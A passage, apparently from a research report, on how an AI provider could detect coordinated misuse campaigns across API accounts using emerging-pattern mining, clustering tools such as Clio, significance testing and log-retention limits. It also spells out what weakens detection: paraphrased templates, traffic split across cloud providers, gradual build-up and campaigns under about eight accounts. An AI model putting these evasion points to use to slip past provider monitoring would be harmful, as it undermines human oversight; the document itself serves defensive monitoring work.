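The growth rate is 6, because 60 recent records have the pattern and only 10 would at the baseline rate. Suppose that 10 of the 60 belong to ordinary customers and the other 50 to colluding accounts in a repeated campaign. The provider can't tell from the counts which records are which.

The 400,000 baseline records come from fewer than 400,000 accounts, because a customer who is active every week contributes four of them. The 40 records with the pattern could therefore come from just ten regular customers.

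The campaign is a tiny part of the traffic. Khilar uses the same proportion, 50 colluders among 100,000 accounts (0.05%), to illustrate what a large service might face. A minimum support of 0.5% would exclude both this pattern and the Alibaba campaign.

### Turning requests into items

Some items can be built without reading the text, because the log already contains the model, the tools the request called, the time of day and the age of the account. For example, "account less than 14 days old" can be an item.

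With account-weeks, the analyst also needs a rule for turning features of requests into features of an account. If one request is enough, a busy account soon has nearly every item and so matches many patterns by chance. If at least half of the account's requests must have the feature, the record won't show the reseller's customer who spent an hour on orthopoxviruses. A sensible compromise might be to require a small fixed number of requests and treat very busy accounts separately.

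A template fingerprint is a way to recognise repeated prompts with little computation. The program removes the parts that vary, such as names and numbers, and computes a short code from the rest, so two prompts from the same template get the same code. This would work well on the Alibaba campaign, whose software inserted one fixed prompt into every request.

Topics are harder because people ask for the same thing in many different words. The best-documented system for grouping them is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built at Anthropic to study usage without having staff read conversations. A language model first writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.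 The standard k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, often thousands, and a language model gives each group a title.

Each group can serve as an item. Clio also extracts features such as the language and the number of turns, and analysts can examine how these combine with topics. They can see how a group's make-up has changed over time and colour a map of the groups by growth rate. This is close to comparing windows, but the analyst explores the combinations by hand, whereas an emerging pattern search would go through them systematically.

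Anthropic has used Clio to find repeated campaigns. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for one violation of that kind, but it removed these accounts because they were coordinated. Both examples come from the chat app. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues published no results from that traffic.

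For general research, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. If each of the 60 accounts had one matching conversation and the analyst sampled half the traffic, the group would have about 30 conversations and Clio would discard it. Safety investigations don't use these minimum sizes, and authorised staff can link the results back to accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and that k-means may group unusual topics badly.

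A provider can also skip the clustering and ask a model a fixed set of questions about every conversation. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) describes doing this for both the chat app and the API, with questions such as how much autonomy Claude had and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use. Each answer becomes an item. A safety team could add questions drawn from expert lists of harmful capabilities.

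Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81. At that price, processing 10 million requests a week would cost roughly $4,900, though long agent sessions would cost much more.

*Learning curves* goes further than Clio's map and reports what Anthropic calls "emerging patterns". The company compared API traffic from February 2026 with a sample from three months earlier, using tasks from O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. It kept the tasks that appeared at least 300 times in the newer sample and had at least doubled. Automated sales outreach and automated trading stood out. This is the simplest form of emerging pattern mining, with one item per pattern and conversations as records. The 60 accounts would need an average of five conversations each in the sample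 to reach the minimum of 300.

### What labelling errors and paraphrase do to a pattern

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Random guessing would have scored 5%, which suggests there were about twenty broad categories. Detecting a pattern as rare as the one in the example would require much finer labels.

Suppose a labeller finds each of the pattern's three items in 90% of the records that have it, and that its misses are independent. It will find all three in about 73% of the records that have them, or 44 of the 60 recent records and 29 of the 40 earlier ones. The growth rate is still about 6, but it is calculated from fewer accounts.

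False labels do more damage. If the labeller wrongly finds the whole pattern in one record per 1,000, it adds about 100 records to the recent week and 400 to the baseline. The counts become 160 and 440, and the growth rate falls from 6 to about 1.5. Even at one record per 10,000, the growth rate falls to 3.5. Requiring three items gives some protection, because the labeller would have to make three separate mistakes on a record with none of them, though only one on a record that already has two.

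Paraphrasing splits one pattern into several. If the fifty colluding accounts use five wordings with different fingerprints, the log contains five patterns of about ten accounts each, and a minimum of 20 recent records would exclude them all. Grouping records by meaning handles paraphrasing better. Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the coordinated cases used formats that simple text matching would have missed, and Liu and colleagues compare embeddings because the surface wording of extraction queries resembles ordinary requests. But a group broad enough to include every paraphrase will also include more ordinary customers. If 200 of them a week belonged to the group instead of 10, the counts would be 250 and 800, and the growth rate only 1.25.

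The labels must also mean the same thing in both windows. If the analyst runs k-means on each week separately, group 17 in March may have nothing to do with group 17 in April. Fixed groups solve this, but a new topic then has no group of its own and goes into the nearest one. Upgrading the labelling model or revising the categories can also produce false changes. *Learning curves*, for instance, used the 2019 occupational codes for one of its figures, whereas earlier reports had used the 2010 version. The analyst can fix this by relabelling the old traffic with the new model or categories, but only while the provider still has the text.

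### Choosing the baseline

A longer baseline makes the earlier support of a rare pattern more reliable. With one baseline week, the example would have about 10 earlier records, and if five of those customers had been on holiday, the growth rate would have doubled from 6 to 12. Over four weeks, five missing records would have raised it only to 6.9. Khilar also uses the four preceding weeks as his reference and moves them forward with the recent window so that slow changes in ordinary traffic don't accumulate.

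A moving baseline can come to include the campaign itself, which lowers the growth rate. If the fifty accounts had already been active in the last baseline week, the earlier count would be 90 and the growth rate 2.7. If the campaign had grown gradually, with 10, 20, 30 and then 40 accounts over the four weeks, the earlier count would be 140 and the growth rate 1.7. In Khilar's experiments, a slow build-up of this kind sharply reduced the detection rate of every detector he built.

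A two-week gap between the baseline and the recent window would leave only the first 30 of the colluding accounts' records in the baseline, and the growth rate would recover to 3.4. However, ordinary traffic would also have more time to change between the two windows.

The mix of requests changes a great deal even without a gap between windows. In Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, personal use makes up about 35% of chat conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so comparing a weekend with the weekdays before it would show a growth rate of about 1.4 for personal use. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. The weekly and daily cycles both cancel out if every window consists of whole weeks.

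Annual cycles are more troublesome. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. That is a growth rate of 8 without any misuse, higher than the campaign's 6. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations. The fall was 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on break and 5 points where term was in progress. Comparing each country with itself would help, but a four-week baseline taken during the holidays will make coursework look new when it rises again after the break. The natural comparison is the same week a year earlier.

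New products cause the most abrupt changes. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. No earlier records included this ability, so every combination containing it would have been a jumping pattern. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on this traffic because they could not predict how people would use the feature, but they had no earlier use to compare it with. Advertising can also abruptly change the mix of account ages. Anthropic's February 2026 sample coincided with its Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, and with the release of a new model. In such a week, "new account" and "uses the newest model" apply to honest customers as well as colluding ones. One option is to leave both items out of the search for a few weeks after a launch and use them only when examining the accounts the search finds.

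### How far back do the logs go?

The provider may no longer have the text it needs. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that, under standard commercial terms, the company deletes API requests and answers within 30 days. Its developer documentation says that conversation content is not retained by default, except for the models it calls Covered Models. For other models, the available text may therefore cover much less than 30 days.

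The Covered Models are Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to version 5.2 of each in November. Anthropic requires their prompts and answers to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. The stored data are then deleted automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires keeping them longer.

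OpenAI also keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, with exceptions for legal duties and for preventing harm. The logs may contain prompts, answers and information derived from them, such as classifier outputs.

The example needs four baseline weeks and the recent week, or 35 days in total. By the time the recent week ends, the provider has deleted the text from the first few days of the baseline. A two-week gap would raise the total to 49 days, and the text from last year's tax season is already gone. The provider could turn requests into items as they arrive and keep only the items, but then it could not relabel the old weeks when its labeller changed. It is also unclear whether the terms would allow the provider to keep topics and templates this way. OpenAI's 30-day limit covers classifier outputs as well as text. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for up to seven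 years, but only for conversations its classifiers have flagged.

Anthropic can keep the text of flagged conversations for up to two years, but they cannot serve as a baseline because they leave out the ordinary traffic from which the analyst would calculate support. Where a contract allows it, Anthropic may also anonymise data for statistical use and keep it longer. It might keep weekly totals for each item this way, but those would not show how often items occur together. For that, the provider would have to keep the items of each record or decide in advance which combinations to count. Longer baselines are easier to keep for account age, billing and request counts, which contain no customer text.

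Customers with zero data retention leave larger gaps in the stored text. Those who want a Covered Model have generally had to accept 30-day retention in at least one workspace. When they do, text from long-standing customers appears in the store for the first time, and their usual work could look like a new pattern. A provider would have to exclude them from the comparison until it had a baseline for them.

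Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to reconcile zero retention with monitoring over time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company must store data for a meaningful period to correlate it "across time and accounts". Under its new system, customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of it. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026, and meanwhile lets some eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction individually, which can miss risks such as coordination across accounts. OpenAI is extending those checks with Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns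 across related interactions and sends the company only a limited signal.

Neither announcement makes clear whether these systems will compare stored traffic across customers. That matters more than the length of the window when a campaign is spread over fifty supposedly unrelated customers. If each customer's data stays in its own storage and only flags leave it, nobody can count how many accounts share a pattern.

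### One provider, several services

Anthropic sells Claude through a chat app, its own API and several cloud companies. A chat user has a personal login, an API customer has an organisation with workspaces and keys, and a cloud company's customer has an account with that company. One operator can hold all three and would appear as three unrelated records, if the provider can see them all.

A provider often can't include requests made through a cloud company in its own log. When a customer uses a Covered Model through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Amazon and Google also offer routes that Anthropic manages, and on those Anthropic handles the data. Anthropic has described proxy services that spread the traffic of their fraudulent accounts over its API and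 third-party clouds. If 30 of the 50 colluding accounts came through a cloud company, the provider's log would have 30 recent records with the pattern instead of 60, and the growth rate would be 3.

Pooling logs from several services can mislead an analyst because customers use each service differently. In September 2025, Anthropic found that API customers used Claude more for coding and office administration than people in the chat app did, so a change in the relative size of the two services would alter the support of many items. Comparing each service separately can also mislead, because customers move between them. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in API traffic and fell by 18% in the chat app, partly because programmers were switching to Claude Code. An analyst with only the API log would have seen growth in work that had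 merely changed services. Running both separate and pooled comparisons would at least show which patterns had moved and which were new to the provider.

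## How can a real change be told from chance?

A growth rate of 6 can be overwhelming or weak evidence of a change, depending on how many records have the pattern. In the example above, 60 of last week's 100,000 records had it, against 40 of the 400,000 baseline records. A pattern with three recent records and two earlier ones also has a growth rate of 6, but three accounts can easily match a pattern in the same week by chance. A statistical test separates the two cases by calculating the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a rise at least as large.

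All the calculations in this section assume that users act independently, meaning that whether one account has a pattern this week doesn't change the chance that another account has it, or that the same account has it in another week. Real users often break this assumption, so the p-values below are a best case.

### Testing one pattern

When a great many accounts each have a small, independent chance of showing a pattern, the number that show it in a week follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

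e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

and the standard deviation is the square root of λ. At the baseline rate, the recent week should have had 10 records with the pattern, give or take about 3. Adding up the probabilities of 60, 61, 62 and so on gives about 6.5 × 10⁻²⁷.

This calculation treats the expected 10 as known, although it is an estimate from 40 records. Fisher's exact test treats both counts as data, arranged in a table.

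| | Recent week | Baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the pattern | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Without it | 99,940 | 399,960 | 499,900 |
| Total | 100,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |

If the pattern were unrelated to the date, the 100 records that have it would be a random draw from all 500,000. Each would have a one-in-five chance of being recent, so about 20 recent records would be expected. The chance of 60 or more is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is several hundred million times the Poisson figure, because this calculation allows for the baseline count being low by luck, but it is still small enough to rule out chance. For the pattern with three recent records and two earlier ones, the p-value is 0.058, or about one in 17.

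Fisher's test treats all the totals in the table as fixed, although the number of records with the pattern would vary if the same five weeks were repeated. Pellegrina and Vandin (2024) note in *Efficient Discovery of Significant Patterns with Few-Shot Resampling* that analysts often accept this simplification because tests without it need far more computation.

A small change can have a tiny p-value. With this many accounts, a rise in support from 10% to 10.5% has a p-value of about 0.0000013, though it is too small to matter to an investigator. The analyst can also require a minimum growth rate, or can test whether growth exceeds a chosen level. Komiyama, Ishihata and colleagues (2017) use such a test in *Statistical Emerging Pattern Mining with Multiple Testing Correction*, checking whether the recent share of a pattern's records exceeds a chosen value. Here a growth rate of 2 corresponds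 to a recent share of one third, and a growth rate of 4 to one half. If 60 of a pattern's 100 records are recent, the p-value is about 0.00000004 against the first level and 0.028 against the second. The pattern has almost certainly more than doubled, but the evidence that it has more than quadrupled is much weaker.

### Testing ten thousand patterns

A mining program examines thousands of patterns, and some will look unusual by luck. Suppose 10,000 patterns each have an expected count of 10 and none has really changed. About 35 will still appear in 20 or more recent records. If the analyst accepts every pattern with a p-value below 0.05, up to 500 unchanged patterns will be among them.

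Much of the literature on emerging patterns does not correct for the number of patterns tested. García-Vico and colleagues describe "Chi emerging patterns", which must pass a chi-squared test, an approximation to Fisher's test for large counts. The cut-off is always 3.84, which gives a 5% false positive rate for a single test, however many patterns the program tests. In a simulation by Komiyama and colleagues, ordinary emerging pattern mining returned an average of 517 real patterns and 3,849 false ones, so 88% of the results were false. The simulation was harsh because the false patterns sat exactly on the threshold, where a small chance variation could push them over it.

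The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 10,000 patterns and an overall rate of 5%, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005. The chance of one or more false findings in the whole search is then at most 5%. A provider that ran the search every week could expect a false finding in two or three weeks of the year. The p-value of the 60-account pattern is well below the 0.000005 threshold.

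The divisor has to include every pattern the search could have reported, a point van Leeuwen and Ukkonen credit to the data-mining researcher Geoffrey Webb. If a program examines 10,000 patterns, keeps the 200 with the highest growth rates and divides by 200, its limit is fifty times too lenient, because it chose those 200 for looking unusual.

Webb's holdout method legitimately reduces the divisor. *Discovering Significant Patterns* (Webb, 2007) showed that standard techniques find many spurious patterns even in random data. With a holdout, the analyst searches one part of the data freely, then tests only the candidates from that search on the other part. A provider could split its accounts at random, keeping all of an account's weeks in the same half. If the first half produced 200 candidates, each would need a p-value below 0.00025 in the second. The 60-account pattern would leave about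 30 recent and 20 earlier records there, which is plenty. Small campaigns would be harder to detect, because splitting the accounts also splits the campaign.

Controlling the false discovery rate is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false patterns among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false pattern at all. The usual procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / 10,000, and accepts that pattern and all those before it. If only one pattern qualifies, its p-value must still be at most 0.000005, but if a hundred qualify, the hundredth can be as high as 0.0005. In a simulation by Komiyama and colleagues, a Bonferroni-type method kept 166 real patterns and reported a false one in about one run in a hundred. A method based on the false discovery rate kept 231 real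 patterns and about four false ones.

A safety team can probably tolerate a few false leads, but the guarantee covers the list as a whole. In the week of a product launch, a hundred obvious and harmless changes would loosen the limit for every other pattern, and the false findings would be concentrated among the weakest patterns on the list, where a small campaign would also be. The basic procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain favourable ways. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli works for any relationship between the tests, but for 10,000 patterns it makes every limit almost ten times stricter.

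Many patterns are closely related because they describe the same accounts, but Bonferroni's correction would count the seven itemsets from one campaign's fixed settings as seven separate tests. The Westfall–Young method accounts for this overlap by shuffling the data. Each record keeps its items but receives a random window label, so any pattern that now seems to have grown has done so by chance. The program shuffles the labels thousands of times and records the smallest p-value across all patterns each time. If 5% of the shuffled sets have a smallest p-value of 0.00002 or less, then 0.00002 is the limit. Seven itemsets that always occur together have the same p-value, so they affect the smallest p-value no more than a single itemset would.

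The drawback of shuffling is computing time. Llinares López, Sugiyama and colleagues recommend 10,000 shuffles in *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015), though 1,000 may do. Their program avoids repeating the pattern search for each shuffle, and in six of 20 tests it was about a thousand times faster than its predecessor. Their largest data set had 515,597 records and 1,657 items, so half a million account-weeks should be manageable. Pellegrina and Vandin's method needs far fewer artificial data sets, which matters most for patterns more complicated than itemsets. Shuffling simulates a world in which nothing has changed, so it cannot directly test whether a pattern has become more than twice as common.

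### Why a new pattern needs at least eight accounts

Some patterns are too rare for any result to be significant. A pattern that occurs in k records has its lowest possible p-value when all k are recent. One fifth of all records are recent, so this p-value is about 0.2^k. The exact value from Fisher's test is very slightly smaller. It is the number of ways to choose k records from the 100,000 recent ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all 500,000.

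A completely new pattern needs at least eight accounts to pass the test, because 0.2⁷ (0.0000128) is above the limit of 0.000005 and 0.2⁸ (0.00000256) is below it. If seven accounts share a template that nobody has used before, the test cannot distinguish this pattern from the flukes that 10,000 patterns will produce.

The statistician Robert Tarone saw that if a pattern can never reach the limit, it can never cause a false finding, so the analyst need not count it in the divisor. But the limit depends on how many patterns the analyst counts, and that number depends on the limit. LAMP, the "limitless-arity multiple-testing procedure" that Terada and colleagues published in 2013, resolves this circularity efficiently by finding the smallest k at which 0.2^k is no larger than 0.05 divided by the number of patterns found in at least k records.

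Suppose a million patterns occur in the logs, but only 15,000 occur in seven or more records and 10,000 in eight or more. At k = 7 the limit would be 0.05 / 15,000, or about 0.0000033, and 0.2⁷ is too large at about 0.000013. At k = 8 the limit is 0.000005, and 0.2⁸ is small enough at about 0.0000026. The analyst can therefore divide by 10,000 instead of a million, which lowers the minimum from eleven accounts to eight. Selecting patterns by k is valid, unlike testing only those with high growth rates, because k counts the records in both windows together and so doesn't show which patterns have grown.

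LAMP still doesn't account for the overlap between patterns. Llinares López and colleagues found that its true error rate was between half and a hundredth of the target, depending on the data. A provider that set a target of 5% might get a true rate of 0.05%, and so miss real changes. Westfall–Young would detect some of them, and might bring the minimum below eight if many patterns overlapped.

The minimum depends much more on the length of the baseline than on the number of patterns. The table assumes the same number of accounts every week and an overall error rate of 5%.

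| Patterns counted | One baseline week | Four baseline weeks | Twelve baseline weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 accounts | 5 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 million | 25 | 11 | 7 |
| 1 billion | 35 | 15 | 10 |

With four baseline weeks, searching five times as many patterns raises the minimum number of accounts by only about one. A twelve-week baseline would lower the minimum from eight to five, but it isn't possible for topics and templates because that data is kept for only 30 days.

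The eight accounts are also a minimum under ideal conditions. One earlier record with the pattern raises the minimum to nine. If the labeller finds the whole pattern in only 73% of the records that have it, a campaign needs about eleven accounts for the labeller to find it in eight. With the holdout and its 200 candidates, a new pattern needs six accounts in the second half alone, so about twelve in all. If ten ordinary customers a week already have the pattern, as in the example, the recent count must reach 32, which takes 22 colluding accounts.

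The large copying campaigns would still be detected, provided that their accounts share a recognisable pattern. Even the smallest pool Anthropic measured, Zhipu's 273 accounts, is far above any of these figures. A campaign of five accounts is harder to detect. If all five shared a brand-new pattern, its p-value would be 0.00032, which would stand out if only one pattern were tested but not if 10,000 were.

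The number of tests is the easiest part for the provider to change. If an investigator already suspects one template, perhaps because another company has reported it, there is only one test, and two new accounts are enough, with a p-value of 0.04. For a list of 100 patterns drawn up in advance, five new accounts are enough. A short list will miss patterns nobody thought of, so it would make sense to run it alongside the broad search. But the investigator must write the list before looking at the recent week, or the divisor is wrong again.

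### The closest precedent: hospital records

Public health researchers built a very similar system to spot disease outbreaks. The system, described in *What's Strange About Recent Events (WSARE)* (Wong, Moore and colleagues, 2005), compares the past day's emergency department records with earlier ones and looks for combinations of features that have become more common. They designed it for outbreaks whose symptoms nobody could specify in advance, such as one caused by a bioterrorist attack. API providers have much the same problem when they don't know what the next misuse campaign will look like.

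The search starts with single features, such as an age group or a part of the city. WSARE scores each with Fisher's test, or with chi-squared when the counts are large, and keeps the best. In one illustration, 6 of the day's 46 patients live in the north-west, against 496 of 10,000 in the baseline, which gives a score of about 0.026. WSARE then pairs the best feature with each of the others. It keeps the best pair only if each feature makes a significant difference given the other, and it usually stops at two features.

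This greedy search is quick, but it can miss a pair of items if neither item changed on its own. Wong and colleagues compared it with a search of all pairs, which took 30 times as long and did no better on their simulated outbreaks. The result could easily be different for API traffic, because a campaign may combine a common topic with a common tool without changing the total for either.

WSARE shuffles the dates among the records 1,000 times and repeats the whole search each time to account for the number of rules it tries. The final p-value is the share of shuffles whose best rule scores better than the best rule in the real data. This is the Westfall–Young idea applied to a single best rule. A Bonferroni correction worked equally well when the search involved only about 50 tests. Although Bonferroni is usually considered cautious, it produced more false alarms than shuffling on artificial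 data with 100 closely related features, possibly because it counted only the tests the greedy search had performed and not all the pairs it could have reached. When analysts run WSARE over a long series of days, they also control the false discovery rate across the days.

Three versions of WSARE chose the baseline differently. Version 2.0 used the days 35, 42, 49 and 56 days earlier, which match the day of the week and leave a five-week gap. Version 2.5 used all past days with the same season, weather, weekday and level of flu, but could not produce a result when too few past records matched. Version 3.0 used the whole history to learn a Bayesian network, a model of how the features depend on one another, and drew 10,000 artificial records from it for a day with the current conditions. A provider could account for weekdays, school holidays and the tax deadline in the same way, though learning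 the yearly cycle takes several years of data.

Wong and colleagues tested the versions on 100 simulated data sets, each with an anthrax release. At one false alarm a month, versions 2.5 and 3.0 detected the release within one to two days, and one day was the fastest possible. Seasonal and weekly cycles made version 2.0 less accurate, along with simpler methods that tracked only daily totals. The simulation included only outbreaks with more than eight cases on at least one day.

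Some evidence also comes from real records. The Israel Center for Disease Control ran WSARE 3.0 on clinic visits from a period in 2004 that included a flu outbreak at a primary school. WSARE detected the outbreak on the second day, as a rise in viral symptoms among children aged 6 to 14 in one area. Two of the seven patterns it reported described this outbreak. In a large American city's emergency data for 2001, version 3.0 reported seven patterns for the whole year. Three were probably due to flu, and three were probably due to clerical errors that recorded patients as over 100 years old. The last was a small, uninteresting shift in how often the records listed a known type of symptom.

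Version 2.0 reported 64 daily findings on the same city's data, and about 60 of them concerned missing hospital codes or two hospitals that had just started sending records. Version 3.0 avoided this problem by ignoring each new hospital until it had a year of history. A large new customer could flood a provider's results in the same way, but the provider can't ignore new accounts for a year, because those are the accounts a campaign is most likely to use.

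A later method combines a test like WSARE's with a detector of unusual individual records. *Anomaly Pattern Detection For Biosurveillance* reports that the combination outperforms either part alone and also improved the detection of network intrusions, a task closer to API misuse. The combination might help when a campaign's requests are individually unusual, but it would add little when they resemble everyone else's.

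WSARE shows that the method can work on real data with an acceptable number of alarms, but at a much smaller scale. The simulated city produced 30 to 50 records on a typical day, so eight cases would be roughly a sixth to a quarter of them. The 60 accounts in the example are only 0.06% of a week's records, and a provider would search thousands of items instead of about a dozen features.

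## What goes wrong when users do not act independently?

The p-values above depend on three assumptions: that accounts active in the same week decide independently what to ask, that the baseline and the recent window are separate samples of customers, and that each account is one person. API traffic violates all three, and each violation distorts the results differently.

### Accounts that arrive in groups

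Benign coordination, meaning similar behavior by many ordinary accounts at once, is common. A lecturer sets an assignment, and 20 students send the same problem in the same week. A company gives its staff a script that puts one template into every request. Somebody posts a clever prompt, and thousands of strangers paste it. A firm updates the software for its AI agents, each of which has its own account, and the next morning all of them call a new tool. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that users of online platforms can converge on similar behavior without explicit coordination.

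In the running example, an average of 10 accounts a week had the pattern during the baseline, and 60 had it last week. Suppose these accounts always arrive in groups of 20, and the number of groups in a week follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one half. The average is still 10 accounts a week, but the weekly counts vary much more than they would if the accounts arrived independently.

| Groups in the week | Accounts with the pattern | Share of weeks |
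|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.7% |
| 1 | 20 | 30.3% |
| 2 | 40 | 7.6% |
| 3 or more | 60 or more | 1.4% |

If accounts acted independently, the chance of a pattern reaching 60 or more accounts in a given week would be below 10⁻²⁵. If they acted in groups of 20, the chance would be 1.4%. With 10,000 such patterns, about 144 would reach 60 accounts each week without any misuse.

The true number of false alarms would be higher, because a pattern doesn't need 60 accounts to pass the test. With 40 baseline records and a correction for 10,000 patterns, 32 recent records are enough. Two groups therefore suffice, and two or more arrive in 9% of weeks. The provider would get about 900 false alarms a week from a procedure that is supposed to produce any at all in only 5% of weeks.

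The design effect measures how much grouping increases the variance. For groups of n accounts it is

1 + (n − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. This is 0 if the members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all do the same thing. In the example n is 20 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 20. The variance rises from 10 to 200, and the standard deviation from about 3 accounts to about 14. Dividing the number of accounts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 60 accounts provide only as much evidence as three independent ones. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same extreme case in medicine: if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no advantage in measuring more than one of them.

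Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* (Nugent and Kleinman, 2021) discusses trials that assign whole hospitals or classrooms to a treatment. With a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1.09 for groups of 10 but about 11 for groups of 1,000. A large company whose employees have only slightly similar habits could therefore cause big swings in a provider's counts.

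Large groups that appear rarely are probably the worst case, because the baseline is unlikely to contain one. Suppose nine independent accounts have a pattern in an average week, and a group of 100 joins them about once in 100 weeks. The long-run average is again 10. A four-week baseline has a 96% chance of missing the group, and would then show about nine accounts a week with no sign of grouping. Among 10,000 such patterns, about 100 would jump to more than 100 accounts in any given week.

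Counts in disease records often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* found this in the weekly counts of 1,333 organisms, or 59% of those studied, most likely because cases cluster in time. The excess variation tended to be greater for the more common organisms. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance* compared two models on weekly counts of respiratory illness in horses. The Poisson model overstated the evidence for an outbreak by several orders of magnitude relative to the model that allowed for the extra variation.

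### Customers who come back

Many of last week's accounts were also active the week before. Suppose 500 accounts had some pattern in the earlier week and 540 had it last week. If these were two separate samples of customers, the rise would be unremarkable, with a p-value of about 0.11. But suppose 480 accounts had the pattern in both weeks, so 20 dropped it and 60 adopted it. If nothing had changed, an account that switched would be equally likely to switch in either direction. The chance that 60 or more of the 80 switches go the same way is about 0.000004, which is low enough to remain significant after the correction for 10,000 patterns.

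This paired comparison, called McNemar's test, works better because regular customers with steady habits cancel out. Ignoring the pairing makes the ordinary test too cautious here, but it can also make the test too lenient, for example when the baseline comes from the previous year and most of those customers have since left. Suppose the 40 baseline records came from just ten regulars. A recent count of 25 would have a p-value of about 0.0005 against 40 independent records over four weeks, but 0.008 against a baseline of ten customers in one week.

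A paired test still assumes that accounts switch independently. If a company gives 60 regular users a new script, the test counts that one decision as 60 separate ones. The test also cannot use new accounts, because they have no earlier week to compare. If all 50 colluding accounts in the running example opened last week, only the 10 regular customers would have pairs with the pattern, and they haven't changed. Treating the missing week as a week without the pattern would wrongly make everything a new account did look like a change.

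A provider could instead compare this week's new accounts with those of earlier weeks. This removes differences between newcomers and regulars, but the comparison is unpaired because the accounts belong to different people. New accounts may also be especially likely to arrive in groups, for instance when a course begins or a company signs up its staff.

Paired tests seem most useful for stolen accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who took an API key from one victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen account has a history from before the theft, so a paired test would show that its activity had changed.

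### Accounts that are not people

During those three weeks, a record of the key's activity could have mixed the thief's requests with the owner's. Resellers and shared company keys create the same problem on a larger scale, because a shared account can show a combination of items that no single user has.

Suppose that 1% of people have each of three unrelated items in a given week, so only one person in a million has all three. If 20 people share an account, it has an 18% chance of showing any one item and a 0.6% chance of showing all three, about 6,000 times the chance for one person. A relay with 5,380 accounts, as many as Moonshot's, would produce about 32 records with the combination if each account carried 20 people's requests. The 100,000 ordinary accounts would produce 0.1 on average. The provider would correctly detect a change, but an investigator would be wrong to read the three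 items as one person's project, because they would usually come from different people.

The opposite error occurs when one operator has many accounts. If a developer runs 60 accounts for 60 copies of a product, one change to the prompt adds 60 records. A test that treats each account as a separate person counts this as 60 independent decisions.

Accounts in a coordinated campaign act alike because one operator controls them, and the provider hopes to detect this dependence. A correction that removed all dependence from the data would also remove the campaigns, so the provider needs one that allows for the usual amount of grouping among users but leaves any excess detectable.

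### Why shuffling accounts gives the wrong answer

The Westfall–Young method and WSARE both estimate what patterns could arise by chance by giving each record a random date or window label. This is valid only if the records are exchangeable, which means that rearranging them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Requests from classmates with the same deadline are not exchangeable with requests from strangers, because the classmates' requests fall in the same week.

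Suppose that the 100 records with the pattern in the running example come from five classes of 20. If the program shuffles accounts one at a time, it scatters each class over all five weeks. The recent week then receives about 20 of the records, give or take four, and practically never 60. Because the shuffling breaks up the classes, an ordinary busy week with 60 of these records looks almost impossible.

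*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) deals with the same difficulty in brain research, where studies may include siblings or several scans of one person. The method allows only rearrangements that preserve the relationships in the data. A program can move whole blocks or rearrange the observations within a block. For the provider, moving whole blocks means giving everyone in a class the same random label. Three or more of the five classes then land in the recent week in 5.8% of shuffles, so 60 accounts are no longer surprising. Rearranging within a block means shuffling the weeks of a single account, which gives a paired test.

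Winkler and colleagues point out that these restrictions can also make real effects harder to detect, because fewer rearrangements remain. But ignoring the relationships is also risky. *Fast and powerful genome wide association of dense genetic data* warns that in genetics, permutation tests that ignore the dependence between individuals lead to invalid inferences.

### Can the provider correct for groups?

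The most direct correction is to count groups instead of accounts. In the example, 60 recent and 40 earlier records become three recent and two earlier groups. The p-value rises from 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.058, which leaves little evidence of a change.

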